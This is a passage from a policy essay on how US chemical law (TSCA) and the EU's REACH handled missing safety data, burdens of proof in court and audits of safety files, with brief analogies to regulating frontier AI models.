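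| Survey | What it examined | What counted as data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 1984 | 40 industrial chemicals within the sample of 100 | Enough sound tests for a complete assessment of health hazards | None had enough |
| Roe and colleagues, 1997 | Random sample of 100 high-volume chemicals that regulators had already singled out for attention | Public results meeting the health part of the OECD screening set | 29 passed, 71 failed |
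| EPA, 1998, as reported by GAO | 2,863 high-volume chemicals | Readily available data on six basic measures of toxicity and environmental fate | 7% had all six, 50% had one to five, 43% had none |
| EPA estimate in GAO, 2005 | Premanufacture notices for new chemicals | Any health or safety test data | About 15% had some |

The pass rate in *Toxic Ignorance* is about four times the rate in EPA's study a year later, but the two results are compatible. *Toxic Ignorance* sampled only chemicals that already interested regulators, which were more likely to have been tested, and it covered only health effects. EPA's study also covered what happens to a chemical in the environment. The National Research Council required far more evidence than either study because its standard was a complete hazard assessment rather than a first screening.

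Small samples limit some of the conclusions. Only ten of the council's 40 industrial chemicals were known to be made in large volumes. None of the ten had an adequate file, but the true share with adequate files could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The council also estimated that 78 percent of high-volume chemicals lacked even "minimal" toxicity information. Roe and colleagues quote that figure before concluding that there had been no significant improvement in thirteen years. Their own figure of 71 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way and rests on a different definition. Their data would not have revealed a modest change in either direction.

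In the council's survey, the committees thought that a complete hazard assessment was possible for about 18 percent of drugs and their inactive ingredients, 10 percent of pesticides, 5 percent of food additives and 2 percent of cosmetic ingredients, but for essentially no industrial chemicals. They attributed the differences largely to intended use and regulatory history, and drugs and pesticides had the longest history of compulsory testing. This suggests that companies produce more data when the law requires it. The evidence is weak, because people would want more tests on something they swallow even if the law did not require them, and because the committees could not see confidential files, which mattered most for drugs. Most of the products that needed approval also had incomplete files on the public record.

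None of the surveys measured how many chemicals were harmful. The National Research Council did not tally the results of the tests it examined, and Roe and colleagues accept that missing data are "only proof of ignorance". An untested chemical may be harmless. Even a chemical with a full set of screening tests may be dangerous, because screening is meant only to identify which chemicals need further study.

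A simple count of tests would have made the chemicals in the *Toxic Ignorance* sample look much better understood than they were. More than 90 percent had been tested for acute toxicity, usually by measuring the dose that kills an animal quickly. But 63 percent had no test for cancer, and more than half had no chronic test of any kind.

Some of the missing data may have existed in company files. Roe and colleagues asked Dow and DuPont to check the scores of 17 of their own chemicals, and the companies agreed with 15 of them. DuPont pointed to a published study that the computer search had missed. Dow had private studies of another chemical and thought they should count. It also argued that toxicologists could reasonably judge one untested chemical by its resemblance to others they knew well. Both of Dow's points are fair if the question is what the manufacturer knows, but Roe and colleagues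 were asking what the public could verify, and the public can't check a private study.

### The voluntary testing programme

In 1998 EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and two industry associations announced the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge, which aimed to fill the gap without using section 4. Companies would volunteer to "sponsor" chemicals and publish the OECD screening data for about 2,800 of them. According to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, the companies were to finish all the tests by 2004 at an estimated cost to industry of $500 million to $700 million, or roughly $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical, a small sum for a product sold by the million pounds.

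Companies soon pledged to cover more than 1,100 chemicals, which a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund described in the group's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* as nearly 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Sponsors could fill each gap with a new test, existing studies or computer models that predict a chemical's properties. The alternatives to new tests reduced the use of laboratory animals, which some people had seriously objected to. The campaign group PETA asked EPA to publish companies' testing plans in advance, so that others could look for existing data and prevent unnecessary tests.

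The Environmental Defense Fund, which had helped to design the programme, gave it a mixed review in *High Hopes, Low Marks*. It credited the programme with publishing basic data on more chemicals, in much less time, than any earlier effort. But EPA had little recourse when a manufacturer stayed out, missed a deadline or sent in poor data.

In 2005, a year after the promised finish, GAO found that more than 300 high-volume chemicals still had no sponsor and that EPA had not adopted a method for deciding which of the sponsored chemicals needed further study. Under the original plan, EPA would require tests on whatever the volunteers left out, and in 2000 it proposed a test rule for 37 high-volume chemicals. But to compel a company that had refused to take part, EPA had to make all the section 4 findings that the voluntary programme had allowed it to avoid, so the old law gave the most protection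 to the companies least interested in testing.

The list covered chemicals that companies had made or imported in large volumes in 1990, so it missed those that reached large volumes later. EPA had no programme for chemicals with low but growing production, and it knew even less about low-volume chemicals than about high-volume ones.

### Did the exemption keep safer chemicals off the market?

TSCA treated chemicals differently depending on whether they were already on the market when the inventory began, which makes the act a kind of natural experiment. If review discourages companies from introducing new chemicals, and old ones need no review, customers may keep using a dangerous old chemical because nobody will pay to introduce a safer one.

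Suppose a company invents a solvent and expects to earn $200,000 from it. EPA reads the premanufacture notice, has doubts, and asks for a test that costs $300,000, so the company drops the idea. The law has spared customers the unknown risks of the new solvent, but they keep buying an older one whose risks are also unknown because nobody has ever tested it.

Some toxicity tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took more than a year. EPA officials told GAO that when the agency asked for data on a new chemical with an uncertain market, companies often abandoned it. Companies had submitted notices for 32,000 new chemicals and withdrawn more than 1,600 of them, or about 5 percent, though not always because EPA had asked for data.

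EPA's method for handling missing data may have given old chemicals a further advantage in the market. Because most notices contained no test results, the agency predicted a new chemical's toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, EPA's models predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about their effect on the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases. EPA believed that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger. That is a sensible bias for a screening tool, but only new chemicals were screened, so only they faced false alarms.

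None of this shows that the abandoned chemicals were safer than those they would have replaced. EPA had asked for tests because it suspected a problem, and in some cases it was presumably right. There is also no count of chemicals that companies never submitted because they expected trouble. However, an average of more than 700 new chemicals a year still reached the market, and the rules for them were not very strict, since about 85 percent of notices arrived without health or safety data. Comparing no review with a fairly light one provides poor evidence of how requiring full proof of safety before release would affect innovation.

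Applegate notes that European officials had the same complaint about their own earlier laws, which were more lenient towards existing chemicals, and that REACH was meant to fix this, among other problems. Exempting AI models already on the market would matter less in the long run, because developers replace models much faster than factories replace solvents. But the exemption could last indefinitely if a developer could keep improving an exempt model under its old name.

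### PFAS and their replacements

The exemption covered PFAS, persistent compounds that DuPont had linked to enlarged livers in rats by the early 1960s. *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, a Legal Planet essay on the failures of chemical regulation, points out that the act in effect presumed PFAS safe and required no tests because companies were already selling them in 1976. DuPont and 3M, two of the largest manufacturers, had evidence of possible harm. They had a duty to report substantial risks from old chemicals too, but EPA could hardly enforce it without knowing that the evidence existed.

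In 1998 3M told EPA it had found PFOS, one of the most widely used PFAS, in human blood and in the environment. In *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*, Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues attribute the disclosure partly to pressure from one of 3M's own ecotoxicologists. In 2001 a lawyer for a farmer suing DuPont sent regulators a 972-page file on a related compound, PFOA. EPA took action against DuPont in 2004 for failing to report information about PFOA on several occasions between 1981 and 2001. DuPont paid a $10.25 million fine and $6.2 million for environmental projects. 3M paid $1.5 million in 2006 without admitting that it had broken the law.

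A survey of public data would have grouped PFOA with chemicals that nobody had ever examined, even though the company selling it had examined it privately. This is a strong reason to make developers hand over what they already know about a product, whatever else the law requires. AI companies have also released models that nobody outside the company had tested.

3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS by the end of 2002, and eight manufacturers later agreed with EPA to phase out PFOA by the end of 2015. Companies turned to a range of substitutes, including PFAS with shorter carbon chains, but many of these also proved persistent and mobile in the environment. Dosunmu and colleagues call this "regrettable substitution", which means replacing a harmful substance with another that also turns out to be harmful. The change probably did some good, since the substitutes were generally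 less toxic than PFOA and PFOS and less likely to build up in living things. But manufacturers often had to use more of them to get the same effect, and there is enough data to assess the hazards of only a few of the thousands of known PFAS.

The European Union had a similar experience, even with REACH in place for most of the period. It restricted PFOS in 2006 and then dealt with other PFAS largely one at a time. Its chemicals agency did not publish a proposal to restrict about 10,000 of them as a group until 2023. Dosunmu and colleagues suggest that regulators should evaluate a substance before giving it a registration number, but warn that assessing chemicals in groups needs careful thought. A ban on a named AI model would have the same weakness as a ban on a named chemical if the developer could replace the model the next day with a similar, untested one.

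### The position since 2016

The 2016 amendments allow EPA to demand tests by issuing an order, without writing a full rule. They require EPA to keep at least 20 existing chemicals under risk evaluation at any time, but they do not require companies to test every existing chemical. Marrapese and colleagues counted 42 at some stage of review at the start of 2026. By then, EPA had also completed regulations for ten existing chemicals since 2016. Efforts to restrict existing chemicals before 2016 had mostly failed, most famously when a court threw out EPA's ban on asbestos. The amendments went further for new chemicals, because EPA can now restrict a new chemical on the grounds that it lacks information about it.

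As of late June 2026, EPA had issued no test order since October 2024, according to Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) in *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. They expected none until the agency had reviewed existing studies that it had told companies to submit under section 8, and it had postponed the deadline for those studies to May 2027. EPA officials had told GAO 21 years earlier that much the same process, collecting existing studies before ordering new tests, was slow and inefficient.

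A separate rule would make companies report what they know about the identities, uses, quantities and health effects of PFAS, and about workers' exposure to them, at an expected cost to companies of nearly a billion dollars. EPA issued the rule in October 2023 and planned to start collecting reports in November 2024, but it has postponed the start several times under both President Biden and President Trump. In November 2025 EPA proposed to exempt imported articles, by-products, impurities and some other categories (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). In June 2026 Duvall and colleagues expected reporting to begin by 31 January 2027. The rule covers PFAS that companies made or imported between 2011 and 2022, so on that schedule even the latest production figures would be about four years old when EPA received them.

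## Court rulings where the regulator had to prove harm

Even when EPA has data on an old chemical, it must use the data to justify a restriction that will survive in court. Section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act sets out what the agency must show. A company that thinks a restriction is too harsh can ask a federal appeals court to strike it down, and an environmental group that thinks it is too weak can also sue.

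### What section 6 requires

As enacted in 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to have "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical presented, or would present, an unreasonable risk. EPA then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements", with options ranging from warning labels to a total ban. It also had to consider the chemical's benefits, whether substitutes existed and how a rule would affect the economy, so a serious danger could count as reasonable if removing it was expensive enough.

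Congress changed much of this in 2016. As Marrapese and colleagues explain, EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement, and EPA must regulate "to the extent necessary" for the chemical to stop presenting an unreasonable risk. When EPA chooses between a ban and a milder restriction, it must still consider whether users will have a practical alternative.

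Under the amendments, a court must still set aside a section 6 rule unless "substantial evidence" in the whole record supports it. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith (1991) explained that this means something less than the weight of the evidence. If a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate, the court should uphold EPA, even if the record would also support the opposite conclusion. An ordinary plaintiff must meet a higher standard and show that their account is more likely true than not.

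Courts disagree about whether the substantial evidence test is stricter than the usual test for agency rules, which asks whether a decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Smith treated substantial evidence as stricter. Judge Ronald Gould (2026) wrote in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that the two tests work similarly in practice when a court reviews an agency's factual conclusions.

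### How EPA lost the asbestos case

EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and by 1986 the agency had concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. Its final rule in 1989 would have banned most asbestos products in three stages. EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Industry challenged the rule, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of it.

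The court accepted that asbestos was toxic and that EPA could use TSCA to deal with it. It objected mainly that EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no further regulation under the act and one with no asbestos manufacturing. The agency had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. EPA never calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost. It thought this unnecessary because no level of exposure was free of risk. Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that EPA should have started with the mildest option and moved up, imposing a ban only after showing that no milder option would be enough.

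The court also faulted the way EPA counted benefits. The agency counted only lives saved until 2000 and treated any later ones as an unquantified bonus. For asbestos pipe, this meant spending $128 million to $227 million to save about three lives, or at least $43 million each. EPA admitted that the cost was high but said that lives saved after 2000 justified it. The court would not let EPA justify the cost with a large benefit it had left uncounted.

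Some of these mistakes favoured the ban and others weakened the case for it. EPA made the benefits look larger by discounting lives from the date of exposure instead of the date of illness, and by refusing to assume that workplaces would adopt the best controls already available. But it made the benefits look smaller by counting them only until 2000. As Smith pointed out, a 20-year-old starting work at the time of the ruling would remain at risk for more than thirty years after that. A better analysis might have strengthened the case for banning some products and weakened it for others.

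EPA had also declined to assess the harm from substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens, saying that it should not delay action on a serious and familiar danger until it had measured every replacement. For products with no substitute, EPA argued that a ban would encourage companies to invent one, and that companies still without one could apply for a waiver. The court noted that the waiver "shifts the burden" to the company, which would have to convince EPA that it deserved an exemption from the ban. It held that the act did not allow EPA to lighten its own burden in this way.

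The court also faulted EPA's procedure. EPA had estimated exposure to some products by analogy with others, but told the public about this method only after the hearings had closed. For some products, these estimates made up most of the analysis. The court refused to treat them as substantial evidence because nobody had been able to challenge them.

EPA lost more because of the number of things it had to prove than because of the strength of proof required. Suppose a court examines six points and strikes down a rule if the agency fails on any of them. An agency with a 90 percent chance of success on each point would win only 53 percent of the time if the points were independent. Real points overlap, so the true figure would differ, but a long list of modest requirements can still be hard to meet in full.

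The court sent the rule back for reconsideration, so EPA could have tried again with a better analysis. It also let EPA ban products no longer made in the country. EPA soon asked which of its first-stage bans this preserved, according to the Fifth Circuit's order in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1992). The first-stage bans covered asbestos clothing, roofing felt, vinyl floor tiles, several other products and any new uses of asbestos.

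Rothschild (2024) writes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that after the ruling, EPA did not again try to use the old TSCA to prohibit the use of a chemical, and that people came to regard the act as a dead letter. Marrapese and colleagues count only one final, enforceable section 6 rule on an existing chemical in the act's first 40 years, a 1978 rule on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). The count would be higher if it included what remained of the asbestos ban. Congress had singled out PCBs in the act itself, so EPA did not have to make the whole case against them itself.

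### The rulings of 2026

In 2016 Congress gave similar treatment to a few other chemicals that are toxic, break down slowly and may build up in living things. Under section 6(h), EPA can regulate them without first carrying out a risk evaluation, and it must reduce exposure "to the extent practicable". One is decaBDE, a flame retardant used in electronics, cars and aircraft. EPA banned its manufacture and sale in 2021, with later dates for some industries, but did not restrict most recycling and disposal of old products. In 2024 it added some limits on discharges to water, and required warning signs and protective equipment for workers handling plastic pallets that contained the chemical, all of which belonged to one company.

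The Yurok Tribe and several campaign groups sued because they thought this was too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, agreed with them in the ruling also known as *Yurok Tribe v. EPA*. EPA had said that recycled products contained little decaBDE. Gould answered that Congress had already judged the chemical dangerous enough that any level of exposure deserved attention. A low level could affect which restriction EPA chose, but EPA still had to choose one. EPA had also said that regulating recycling would be too expensive, citing testing costs of $50 to $350 per article, but those figures came from tests for lead and plastic softeners in children's products.

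EPA had considered only a complete ban on recycling articles that contained decaBDE, not narrower measures such as concentration limits for scrap cars and electronic waste. In 1991 a court had faulted EPA for seeking a ban without considering intermediate options, and now another court faulted it for seeking to do nothing without considering them. The substantial-evidence test can therefore be used against inaction as well, provided that the law gives the agency a clear duty to act.

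*East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* was an industry challenge concerning methylene chloride, a solvent found in some paint strippers. In 2020 EPA examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them, as Bergeson (2026) recounts in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. It later replaced these findings with a single one for the whole chemical. Its 2024 rule prohibited 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an eight-hour average limit of 2 parts per million in workplace air. The existing federal workplace limit was 25 parts per million.

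On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated EPA's methylene chloride rule and the risk finding it was based on, and rejected a petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter regulation. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the court required EPA to judge each use separately. The court found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment, and it questioned whether EPA had shown that limits so far below the existing ones were necessary. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, adds that the judges sharply criticized EPA's risk assessment method and said the agency could not dismiss evidence in the record without strong reasons.

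Most uses of methylene chloride may still be unsafe. The 2020 evaluation had already judged each use separately, and EPA found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), a law firm's review of the act, EPA's evaluations of the first ten chemicals under the new law, which included methylene chloride, also allowed for some protective equipment. Correcting those two errors might therefore leave many of the restrictions justified, although the court's criticism of the risk assessment went beyond them.

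EPA's defence was also half-hearted. The Biden administration wrote the rule, but the Trump administration had to defend it. Three weeks before the hearing in June 2025, EPA told the court that it would no longer support two of its earlier positions, which it planned to reconsider in a new rule: its single finding for the whole chemical and its treatment of protective equipment (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). EPA defended most of the rest, but Judge Edith Jones called the rule "very, very, very stringent" at the hearing (Borst, *Judges grill Trump admin over 'blurry' defense of toxics rule*, 2025).

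Opposing sides won the two disputes over EPA's reasons, but in both cases people remained exposed while EPA did more work, because the default for a product already on the market is that people keep using it. The Ninth Circuit left the decaBDE rule in force and told EPA to add to it, so unregulated recycling and disposal could continue in the meantime. The Fifth Circuit removed the methylene chloride restrictions entirely.

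Asbestos has also returned to the Fifth Circuit. In March 2024, 33 years after losing there, EPA issued a new ban on chrysotile asbestos that ends most uses within two years and the last in 2037. The challenge, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, depends partly on the words "to the extent necessary". EPA set exposure limits to protect workers until the ban takes effect, and industry argues that if those limits make the work safe enough for now, a ban goes further than necessary. If the court agrees, regulators will have a reason not to offer temporary protection, because a company could use it as evidence against the permanent rule. EPA would also have to show again that milder measures would fail, which looks a lot like the requirement that Congress repealed.

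In May 2026, the industry groups stopped asking the court to vacate the risk evaluation, leaving only their challenge to the rule itself (American Chemistry Council, *2026 ACC Withdrawal of Issues*, 2026). At the June 1 hearing, EPA's lawyer said that if the agency could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical, according to ADAO (2026), an asbestos victims' group suing for a stricter rule. The judges spent some of the hearing on whether the challengers on either side had shown an injury that entitled them to sue (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case*, 2026). A ruling on that ground would not decide whether the ban was lawful.

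### How much the cases prove

Defenders of the Fifth Circuit's decisions can argue that the court caught real errors. A ban on asbestos pipe that costs $43 million or more per life saved is hard to justify when the same money might save many more people elsewhere, and a ban that pushes manufacturers towards another carcinogen may save nobody. Manufacturers replaced PFOS and PFOA with other persistent compounds, which shows that the worry about substitutes was reasonable. A regulator that never has to explain its choices can act for political reasons, and a small firm may not survive an arbitrary ban.

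Critics answer that the burden of proof makes action after release rare, however good the science. Action was rare before 2016, but it is less clear that the court caused this. EPA had completed little under section 6 in the 15 years between the act and the 1991 ruling, apart from the PCB rule and the asbestos ban, and the ruling can't explain inaction that came before it. The statute was already demanding, and the agency may also have lacked money or political support. The ruling gave EPA a further reason to avoid section 6, but it also gave detailed instructions for a second attempt, which EPA never made.

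A few lawsuits can't show how often justified restrictions fail. Companies choose which rules to challenge, so the cases leave out rules that industry could accept. They also leave out rules that EPA never wrote because it expected to lose, and discouraging the agency in this way may be the main harm caused by the burden of proof. Counting the rules EPA issued is a better way to measure that effect. A low count could also mean that few chemicals deserved a restriction, but the surveys of missing data give little reason to assume that.

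The Fifth Circuit's decisions may not be typical of other courts. In *Labor Council v. EPA*, the Second Circuit upheld an earlier section 6 rule that stopped retailers from distributing paint strippers containing methylene chloride. It called the ban a reasonable way to eliminate the risk to consumers. That rule was much narrower than the one in *East Fork*, so the different outcomes may be due to the rules as much as the judges.

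EPA has restricted existing chemicals much more often since 2016, which suggests that the wording of the burden matters. But five of the ten restrictions that Marrapese and colleagues count came under section 6(h), where Congress had excused EPA from evaluating the risk. The other five went through the ordinary process, and it is too early to say that this process works. Of these five rules, the Fifth Circuit has vacated the one on methylene chloride and heard the challenge to the one on asbestos. It has also paused a case about the rule on the solvent perchloroethylene so that EPA could revise it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025).

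EPA has sometimes tried to avoid using section 6. For decades, a company called Inhance had treated plastic with fluorine, a process that produced PFAS. EPA tried to stop it with orders under section 5, which covers new chemicals and significant new uses of old ones. Justia's summary of the case, *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024), explains that the Fifth Circuit would not accept a decades-old process as a "new" use. EPA could still act under section 6, but it would have to weigh the costs and benefits.

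Members of the public can also petition EPA to regulate a chemical and, if it refuses, ask a district court to make its own finding of unreasonable risk. Campaigners won such a finding on fluoride in drinking water, but the Ninth Circuit vacated the resulting order in May 2026. The court did not decide whether the risk was unreasonable, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

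### What an AI regulator would have to put on the record

If a law gave an AI regulator the same burden, a developer could challenge a restriction on much the same grounds. The table applies the requirements from the Fifth Circuit's rulings on asbestos and methylene chloride to AI. The right-hand column is an extrapolation, since no court has applied these tests to a frontier model.

| What the court wanted from EPA | What an AI regulator might need |
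|---|---|
| A separate risk finding for each use | Separate evidence for, say, a chatbot, a coding agent and downloadable weights |
| Evidence about how workers protect themselves | Evidence of how often users get past the model's safeguards |
| Costs and benefits of milder measures | Tests showing that filters, customer vetting or usage limits would not be enough |
| The danger of likely substitutes | An estimate of how many users would switch to another model, and how safe it is |
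| Methods open to comment before the decision | Publication of the tests behind the restriction |

The second requirement seems fair, and red teaming could help meet it. A regulator that tested a model with its safeguards removed would be making the same kind of assumption EPA made about unprotected workers, and would need to show that determined users could remove the safeguards.

Publishing the tests would be harder, because developers could train on the questions and some questions might reveal how to build a weapon. But if a restriction is based on secret questions, the developer can complain, as the asbestos companies did, that it had no chance to dispute the evidence. A law could let the developer's experts see the tests in confidence, but the public would then have to trust a record it could not read.

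Time would be a bigger problem. EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban and still left out analysis that the court considered essential. A frontier model may be replaced within a year, so a regulator would have to write rules for a class of models. Developers could then demand evidence about each model in the class, or argue that the latest version differed from the ones the regulator had tested. *Inhance* suggests that if new models faced a stricter rule, developers would also dispute whether an updated model counted as new.

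An AI regulator would also have less evidence. Asbestos had already made people ill, and EPA had more than 100 studies to work with. For a new model, the regulator might have only a few weeks of tests and an argument about a disaster that has never happened, so the law's definition of risk would matter a great deal. According to Latham & Watkins, a draft bill to amend TSCA, which Republicans on a House committee released in January 2026, would have EPA consider only hazards and exposures "more likely than not" to result in an unreasonable risk. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator might have to ignore a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, unless the law made clear that such a chance was itself an unreasonable risk. Requiring proof that the danger was imminent would make the regulator's task even harder.

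Legislators could avoid much of this by following section 6(h). An AI law could list the capabilities that justify a restriction, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. The regulator would still have to prove that a model had the capability, but would not have to prove each time that the capability was dangerous enough to regulate. Writing the list would be the hard part. Congress took its list of persistent chemicals from a plan that EPA updated in 2014, by which time scientists had been studying some of them for decades.

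## Audits of the safety files that REACH requires

Unlike TSCA, REACH has a "no data, no market" principle, so a regulator can demand a test without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. But someone still has to check whether the safety files are any good.

### What goes into a file

Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU has to register it. Polymers are exempt, and so are substances that other laws cover, such as medicines. *No data, no market* (2023), a paper by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, reports that about 26,000 substances are registered, and that most of the roughly 100,000 substances on the EU market, excluding polymers, never are.

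The tests depend on how much each company makes or imports, and each tier adds to the ones below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main additions to the file |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a first screen for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish, and a chemical safety report |
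| 100 | A 90-day study of repeated doses, effects on unborn young in one species, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 | Effects on unborn young in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction, sometimes a cancer study |

For the animal tests at the two upper tiers, a company that lacks a result files a proposal to do the test. ECHA must approve the proposal before a laboratory starts, to prevent needless use of animals. The company can sell the chemical in the meantime, so for some of the most important studies, "no data, no market" requires only a plan to get the data. ECHA reviewed 161 testing proposals in 2024 and issued 92 decisions, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Annual Evaluation Report*.

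Companies that sell the same substance share one set of hazard data. A newcomer first asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance, and ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 5,131 such inquiries for 2025. If someone has, the newcomer normally joins the existing registration, pays part of the cost of the tests and adds its own details, such as its tonnage. Sharing saves money and reduces animal testing, but one poor study can support the registrations of dozens of companies.

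The chemical safety report, required from 10 tonnes a year, is the part of REACH that most resembles a safety case. Suppose rats show no ill effects from 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day. The company divides this by a safety margin, say 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, which gives a safe level of 1 milligram per kilogram a day. It then estimates that a worker absorbs 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day, so the ratio of exposure to the safe level is 0.3. Any ratio below 1 counts as adequate control. If the ratio were above 1, the company would have to change the conditions of use, for instance by requiring gloves or better ventilation, and pass these instructions to its customers.

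A company has to estimate exposure only if it has found the substance hazardous, so a company that has not looked hard for hazards can skip much of the work.

### Completeness before sale, quality afterwards

Before ECHA issues a registration number, it checks only that the file is complete. Software, sometimes with help from staff, checks that each heading contains either a test result or a reason for omitting one. The regulation expressly excludes data quality from this check. A company may start production or import if ECHA has not objected within three weeks.

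In 2025, ECHA refused about 1 percent of the files companies submitted. It received 13,978 files, including updates, checked 31 percent of them by hand, and asked for changes 639 times. It issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones. Some of the negative ones were because the company had not paid its fee.

REACH registration is self-certification with later audit. Before sale, a company bears only the burden of production, meaning that it must submit safety evidence. It does not have to persuade anyone that the evidence is good unless it is audited, which may never happen. An AI law would work similarly if it required developers to submit a safety report before release but did not require anyone to evaluate the report first. Some existing AI rules also rely on reports that developers write themselves.

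REACH has a stricter procedure, called authorisation, for a small group of substances that can cause serious harm, such as cancer or infertility, or that persist and build up in living things. ECHA first puts a substance on a candidate list, which had 253 entries by the end of 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). The Commission can then move it to the authorisation list. After a set date, nobody may use the substance without permission for that use. The applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately or, if it can't, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

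Authorisation under REACH is close to licensing, and it covers far fewer products than registration. ECHA received about 230 applications between 2021 and 2025, nearly 90 percent of them for one family of chemicals, the chromium(VI) compounds. Even in authorisation, the regulator depends on what applicants tell it. ClientEarth complains that ECHA's committees relied so heavily on applicants' data that they overlooked the best practices already on the market.

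### Results of the audits

ECHA judges a file's quality in a compliance check. Its staff read the studies in the file and the company's reasons for leaving others out, and ask for more if anything REACH requires is missing or unconvincing.

In 2016 ECHA carried out 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for more data, so about 91 percent of the files fell short, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Results had not improved much by 2025, when ECHA made 214 checks and sent 208 requests, a rate of about 97 percent, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). Some of those requests may have come from checks that began earlier, so the true rate could be lower.

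ChemRadar reports that ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 files between 2021 and 2025 and issued 1,198 decisions, which asked for 6,693 missing items. Each check covers every company that shares the data, and in 2025 the average check covered between five and six registrations. At that rate, 10,000 files would amount to about 1,800 checks, and roughly two-thirds of them would have led to a decision. Dividing decisions by files gives only 12 percent, which understates how often checks led to decisions because it counts each company's file separately.

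These failure rates apply only to the files ECHA checked. ECHA screens its database for substances of possible concern and concentrates its checks on them, so its sample probably contains more bad files than a random one would.

British figures suggest that audit results can depend heavily on which files are checked. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) runs the UK's own version of REACH and has concentrated its checks on substances that had no EU registration before 2021. By the end of 2024 it had checked 38 registrations and asked for more data in six cases, or 16 percent, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)*. But 35 of the 38 were for amounts under 100 tonnes, where REACH requires fewer tests and companies therefore have fewer chances to make mistakes. The next year, six of 13 checks, or 46 percent, led to draft decisions, according to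 HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. With numbers this small, the rate could easily be anywhere between 16 and 46 percent.

ECHA's checks give a rough lower limit on the share of EU substances with deficient files, regardless of how it chose which files to check. By the end of 2025, it had checked 34.5 percent of substances registered above 100 tonnes. If two-thirds of those had gaps, then at least 23 percent of all substances above that threshold had a deficient file when ECHA looked, even if every unchecked file was perfect. If 91 percent had gaps, as in 2016, the minimum rises to 31 percent.

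German federal bodies, including the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, have also audited files. A study for Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), started from data, some of it ECHA's own, indicating that a "relevant part" of the files did not meet the requirements. It then examined how the completeness check and the later evaluation worked in practice and developed options for improving the files.

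REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the files in each tonnage band. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent, to be met by the end of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and by the end of 2027 for the rest. ECHA also set a target of checking 30 percent of all registered substances by 2027, according to Citeline's *ECHA To Ramp Up REACH Compliance Checks*.

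ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports that ECHA has checked 16,100 files since 2009, or 23.5 percent of all those submitted. But these files covered only 2,380 substances, about 9 percent of the 26,000 in ClientEarth's count. A year earlier, National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) put the number of substances at 3,200. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures must use different definitions, but on either one, about nine in ten registered substances have not had a compliance check. Most of the unchecked substances are low-volume chemicals. ECHA has at least screened all the high-volume files, which is quicker than a full check.

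A request for data does not always produce the data. ECHA examined 241 responses in 2025 and found 70 percent of them sufficient. It referred the others to national authorities for enforcement. (ChemRadar gives the same two figures for 2024, so one of the years may be wrong.)

### Why files fall short

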